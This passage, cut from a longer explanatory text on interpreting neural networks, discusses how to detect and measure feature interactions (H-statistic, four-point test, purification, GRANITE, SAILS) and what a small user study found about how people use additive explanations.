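| C (2, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

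The squared differences add up to 2 and the squared centred outputs add up to 32, so H² is 2/32, or about 0.06, and H is 0.25. For the product x₁x₂ with independent uniform features, H² is 1/7 when the features range over [0, 1] and 1 when they range over [−1, 1]. Like the additive share, H² depends on the range of the data as well as on the formula.

The calculation is slow because, according to *Feature Interaction*, one pair of features can require 2n² runs of the model for n rows. For the 17,000 rows of bicycle data, that is up to 578 million runs for each of the 66 pairs formed by the 12 features. A sample of 300 rows reduces this to 180,000 runs per pair, but small samples make the statistic unstable.

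Oh's results on networks suggested a more serious problem. Because H² is a ratio, a negligible interaction can score highly. On [−1, 1], H² equals 1 for both x₁x₂ and 0.001·x₁x₂. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports what looks like such a case. For a boosted tree model trained on a known formula, the H-statistic missed the true interaction between x₁ and x₂. The two highest-scoring pairs were x₈ with x₉ and x₇ with x₁₀, but none of these four features appears in the formula. Friedman and Popescu advise testing only features that matter to the model overall, which should remove many such pairs. Reporting the numerator too, in the units of the prediction, would reveal them.

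Friedman and Popescu judge whether a value of the statistic is large by comparing it with values obtained when there is no interaction. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) explains that the analyst generates artificial datasets without interactions, fits a model to each, and recomputes the statistic. Networks trained on such data would still learn some spurious interactions, so the comparison shows whether the observed value exceeds what training tends to produce when the data contain no interaction. Because this tests for an interaction in the data, a value within the range found on the artificial datasets can still come from an interaction that the network computes.

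### The four-point test

A simpler test needs only four outputs. For a network with two features, choose two values of each, a and a′ for the first and b and b′ for the second, and calculate

F(a, b) − F(a, b′) − F(a′, b) + F(a′, b′)

If F is additive, the result is zero because the terms cancel, as they did in the argument that exclusive-or isn't additive. In Gao and Sun's additive table, comparing x₁ = 1 with x₁ = 3 gives 100 − 120 − 70 + 90 = 0. In the table with an interaction, the same comparison gives 100 − 120 − 70 + 130 = 40.

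With more features, a is the value of one feature and b stands for all the others. The test takes two rows, swaps one feature between them, and calculates the difference between the summed outputs for the original rows and the summed outputs for the two hybrids. Di Cecco proves that a function is additive if and only if this difference is zero for every feature and every pair of possible inputs. If the function is additive, the terms cancel and the difference is zero. The proof of the converse uses a fixed reference row. If the difference is always zero, replacing one feature by its reference value changes the output by an amount that depends only on that feature's value. Replacing the features one at a time turns any row into the reference row, so the output is a constant plus a sum of one-feature changes.

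The four-point test also detects interactions that derivatives miss. An interaction is usually identified by a nonzero mixed second derivative, but a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so that derivative is zero within each piece. For the single unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), it is zero everywhere except along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where the unit switches on. The four-point test with values 0 and 1 uses points on both sides of this line and gives 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1.

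Averaging the result for one row over many partner rows gives the total of all interactions that involve the chosen feature in that row. This total is the gap between what Oh calls the in-context and standalone effects. Squaring the results before averaging gives an overall measure for the feature, which Di Cecco uses to track interactions during training. If the features are independent, this measure equals four times the variance of the interactions involving that feature.

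Di Cecco's quadrilateral loss adds this measure to the training error, multiplied by a weight λ, so that the network learns to avoid interactions. This is the penalty behind the earlier result on California house prices. Following each feature through training showed that the largest interactions were not the hardest to remove. Here are three features from one run:

| Feature | Before the penalty took effect | At the end | Reduction |
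|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude | 0.870 | 0.0006 | 1,518 times |
| Latitude | 0.899 | 0.0007 | 1,342 times |
| Average occupancy | 0.011 | 0.0019 | 6 times |

Average occupancy started with the smallest interaction of the eight features and ended with the largest. Over 20 runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between features' initial and final interactions averaged 0.25 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.81. A ranking of interactions in an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to which ones would remain in a more additive network.

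The penalty can even improve accuracy on small datasets. With λ = 3, the mean squared error on wine quality fell from 0.480 to 0.454, and the network improved in all ten runs. Most of the interactions it lost were presumably overfitting.

However, the penalty changes the network, so curves drawn afterwards don't explain a network already in use. The four-point test can still be used to measure interactions in that network. Di Cecco writes that the penalty applies only where there are data, but two of the four inputs mix feature values from two different rows. When features are correlated, the test therefore relies on unrealistic combinations, as partial dependence does.

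### Adding terms for pairs

Once the important pairs are known, a distilled surrogate can include them:

g(x) = c + Σⱼ hⱼ(xⱼ) + Σⱼₖ hⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each pair has its own plot, usually a heat map. The 46 features in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs, so in practice a surrogate includes only some of them.

Tan and colleagues compared tree surrogates with and without pairwise interactions. The table shows how accurately they predict the labels, measured by root-mean-square error for the first two datasets and by AUC in percent for the others.

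| Dataset | Curves only | Curves and pairs | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles (error) | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Loans (error) | 2.35 | 2.13 | 1.91 |
| Magic (AUC) | 90.75 | 90.75 | 94.06 |
| Pneumonia (AUC) | 82.24 | 82.23 | 82.18 |
| Credit (AUC) | 79.42 | 79.44 | 79.37 |

Adding the pairs closes about three quarters of the gap in squared error between the additive surrogate and the network on the bicycle data, and about half of it on the loan data. The most important bicycle pair is probably hour and working day, because demand peaks at commuting times on working days and in the afternoon on other days. On the pneumonia and credit data, the curves alone predict as well as the network, so the pairs could add little. These comparisons measure predictive accuracy, so they don't show whether the pairs brought the surrogate closer to the network's outputs.

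The result on the Magic data is harder to interpret because adding pairs made no difference, but a single decision tree, which can combine many features, raised the AUC to 91.44. The missing interactions may involve three or more features, or the algorithm may have chosen unhelpful pairs. Trees can't safely replace additive surrogates in general, since the decision tree's AUC on the pneumonia data was only 79.38, almost three points below the additive surrogate's.

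### Purification

Pair terms bring back an ambiguity described earlier, because effects can move between the curves and the pair terms without changing any prediction. A surrogate's curves can therefore be flat even when both features have main effects.

Lengerich and colleagues remove this ambiguity with an algorithm they call purification, which moves as much as possible out of the pair terms and into the curves. It works on functions that are constant within each cell of a grid, such as surrogates built from trees. The steps are:

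1. Find the average of each row of the pair's table, weighted by how common each cell is in the data.
2. Subtract it from the row and add it to the first feature's curve.
3. Do the same for the columns and the second feature's curve.
4. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
5. Move the average of each curve into the constant.

Suppose a surrogate of the AND function has flat curves and puts everything in the pair term, and the four inputs are equally common.

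| Input (x₁, x₂) | Original pair term | After subtracting row averages | After subtracting column averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The row averages are 0 and 0.5. Once these are subtracted, the column averages are −0.25 and 0.25. After centring, the predictions are unchanged, both curves rise from −0.25 to 0.25, the constant is 0.25, and the pair term contains only the interaction.

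One pass is enough here because all the cells have equal weight. With correlated features, correcting the columns disturbs the rows, so the algorithm needs more passes. In tests on random tables, almost all the movement happened in the first pass, though strong correlations can slow the algorithm down. For surrogates with terms for three or more features, the algorithm starts with the largest sets of features and works down to the curves.

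For California house prices, the unpurified map of latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artifact by separating the joint effect of the two coordinates from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco on the single-feature curves. In intensive-care records, purification substantially changed the risk curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, even though the training algorithm had fitted the single-feature curves before the pairwise interactions.

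The purified curves depend on how the cells are weighted. Lengerich and colleagues tried equal weights, weights based on the number of rows in each cell, and a mixture of the two. For models that imitated COMPAS, a score used in US bail decisions, this choice considerably changed the strength of the main effects, so anyone publishing purified curves should say which weights they used.

### Separate curves for parts of the data

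Pair plots give one explanation for all the data. The alternative is to divide the data into regions where the network is nearly additive and draw ordinary effect curves in each. In the earlier example of 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is either −1 or 1, the curve for x₁ is flat for all the data together, but dividing the data by x₂ gives two curves that show the exact effect of x₁ for every row in their group.

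GRANITE, the method of Herbinger and colleagues, searches for such regions automatically:

1. Take a sample of rows. For each feature, run the network on every combination of one row's value for that feature with another row's values for the rest.
2. For each row and feature, find how far the output differs from its average when only that feature varies. Compare this with the height of the centred partial dependence curve. The gap is the average of the four-point test over partner rows, so it is zero everywhere if the network is additive.
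3. Square the gaps and add them up over features and rows.
4. Try dividing the rows at up to 40 points along each feature, recalculating the total within the two parts. The stored outputs are enough for this, so the network doesn't have to run again.
5. Keep the division with the smallest total, then repeat within each part, up to a chosen depth and with at least 20 rows in every region.
6. Undo divisions that reduce the total too little to justify an extra region.

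Herbinger and colleagues applied this to a boosted tree model of hourly bicycle rentals, using 1,000 rows and ten features, which takes about ten million predictions. It produced three regions, defined by working day and hour. The curve for hour had commuting peaks on working days and a broad afternoon peak on other days, whereas the overall curve mixed the two patterns. The remaining interaction was mostly between hour and temperature. A variant that allows pair terms within regions divided the data only by working day and showed hour and temperature together in a heat map for each region.

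They also measured how much interaction remained in neural networks trained on the same data. The table compares those amounts with the interaction remaining in the product x₁x₂ for independent features on [−1, 1], where each division halves the range of x₂.

| Largest number of regions | Bicycle network | Product x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 26% | 25% |
| 4 | 10% | 6% |
| 8 | 3% | 2% |

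The large drop to 3% isn't evidence of a few distinct patterns of behaviour, because the product's interaction shrinks just as quickly and the product has no natural boundaries. Halving a feature's range divides the variance of the product's interaction by four. With two regions, the curve for x₁ has a slope of ½ where x₂ is positive, but the slopes for individual rows there range from 0 to 1. Eight regions would improve on this, but with ten features the reader would have up to 80 curves to compare. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best when effects change abruptly.

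When the effect of one feature changes gradually with the others, *SAILS* can explain the change without creating regions. It divides that feature's range into intervals and measures the slope of the output across the interval for each row, as accumulated local effects do. Within an interval, differences in slope between rows must come from interactions, so it fits an additive model to the slopes, with one curve for each of the other features. For the function x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, the slope with respect to x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂, and the fitted curve for x₂ would recover the 0.5x₂ term.

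When the researchers applied this to a boosted tree model of electricity use in a Moroccan city, the additive models reproduced an average of 96% of the variation in slopes. In the resulting plots, for example, dark days appeared to raise daytime consumption, presumably because of lighting. In simulations, the method reliably detected interacting features, but its plots were less accurate when features were strongly correlated or when three or more interacted.

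### Which explanations people can use

Tan and colleagues tested how well 50 people could use different explanations of their bicycle network. The participants were science and engineering PhD students or college-educated people who had taken a machine learning course. Each person saw only one explanation:

- **24 people** saw either additive curves for five features or a decision tree of depth 4.
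- **14 people** saw either curves for two features or a tree of depth 2.
- **12 people** saw either a sparse linear model with two features or a set of five rules.

The reported percentages suggest that each group was split equally, so the table's columns represent about 12, 12, 7, 7, 6 and 6 people. The first row gives each explanation's error, and a dash means the task didn't apply.

| | Five curves | Depth-4 tree | Two curves | Depth-2 tree | Linear model | Rules |
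|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% | 83% | 0% |
| Ranked all five features correctly | 45% | 0% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Calculated a change in prediction | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Average minutes taken | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 14.9 |

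The curves were best at showing patterns. Three quarters of the people who saw five curves described the morning and late-afternoon peaks in demand, while nobody who saw the depth-4 tree did. Two thirds of those who saw the rules also found a rush-hour peak, because it appeared directly in some rules. The small tree and the linear model were much better than the curves for calculating a change in the prediction, but they described the network less accurately.

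The groups were so small that many of the differences are uncertain. The gap between 33% and 25% in the calculation task is one person. The study also tested only whether people could read an explanation, and someone could read a curve correctly but still be wrong about the network. In the calculation task, people had to work out how demand changes when the temperature rises from 15 to 20 at 11 o'clock. The hour makes no difference to the answer with additive curves, but Herbinger and colleagues found that the effect of temperature does depend on the hour in their model of bicycle rentals.

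Tan and colleagues conclude that practitioners made better use of additive explanations, even though explanations with interactions can be more accurate. The conclusion is reasonable for the trees and rules they tested. But nobody in the study saw heat maps for pairs of features or separate curves for regions, so the study doesn't show whether those would have been harder to use.

### The cost of a guaranteed explanation

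Interactions also make the answers to some questions about a network much harder to compute. One such question is which features are enough to guarantee a single prediction. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values keeps the predicted class the same, however the other features vary within an allowed range. The full set is always sufficient, so the useful answer is the smallest sufficient set.

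For an additive network, finding a small set of features that guarantees the prediction when fixed is manageable. Suppose the score is 3, any score of at least zero means "yes", and letting each of three features vary could lower the score by at most 1, 1.5 and 4 respectively. Letting the first two vary lowers the score by at most 2.5, so fixing the third alone guarantees a "yes". Because these drops add up, one can measure each feature separately and let those with the smallest drops vary first. With interactions, the drop from letting one feature vary depends on which others also vary, so this shortcut fails.

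*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that add up terms for small groups of features. In a purely additive network, the number of checks needed to find the smallest sufficient set grows only linearly. The paper proves that with groups, the problem can be as hard as for a general network, even if no group exceeds some fixed size. Under standard assumptions, the number of checks then grows exponentially in the worst case, and each check is itself a hard problem. The theorem establishes this for some fixed group size, which may be larger than two.

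The problem becomes manageable again in two cases. In the first, the interactions are sparse, so the features form small clusters that don't interact with each other. On nine datasets, the algorithm for this case found smaller sets on average than two methods that remove features one at a time. For one credit dataset, its sets contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the other two methods.

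The second case uses a stricter definition of sufficiency, which lets a free feature take different values in different terms. Suppose x₂ appears in two terms, which contribute −2 and 3 when x₂ = 0, and 3 and −2 when x₂ = 1. The total is 1 either way, so changing x₂ doesn't change the prediction. Under the stricter definition, both terms could contribute −2 at once, so x₂ would have to stay fixed. This definition lets us find each term's worst case separately and add them up, but the sets of fixed features may be larger than necessary.

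Effect curves are still easy to compute, because interactions don't increase the number of runs that partial dependence needs, and pair plots need only more runs of the same kind. The curves take little computation because they describe average behaviour, while a sufficient set has to hold for every allowed input. Finding a sufficient set for an additive surrogate instead doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the guarantee would apply to the surrogate. It would carry over to the network only with a proven limit on how far the two can differ across all allowed inputs, and high average fidelity doesn't provide that limit.
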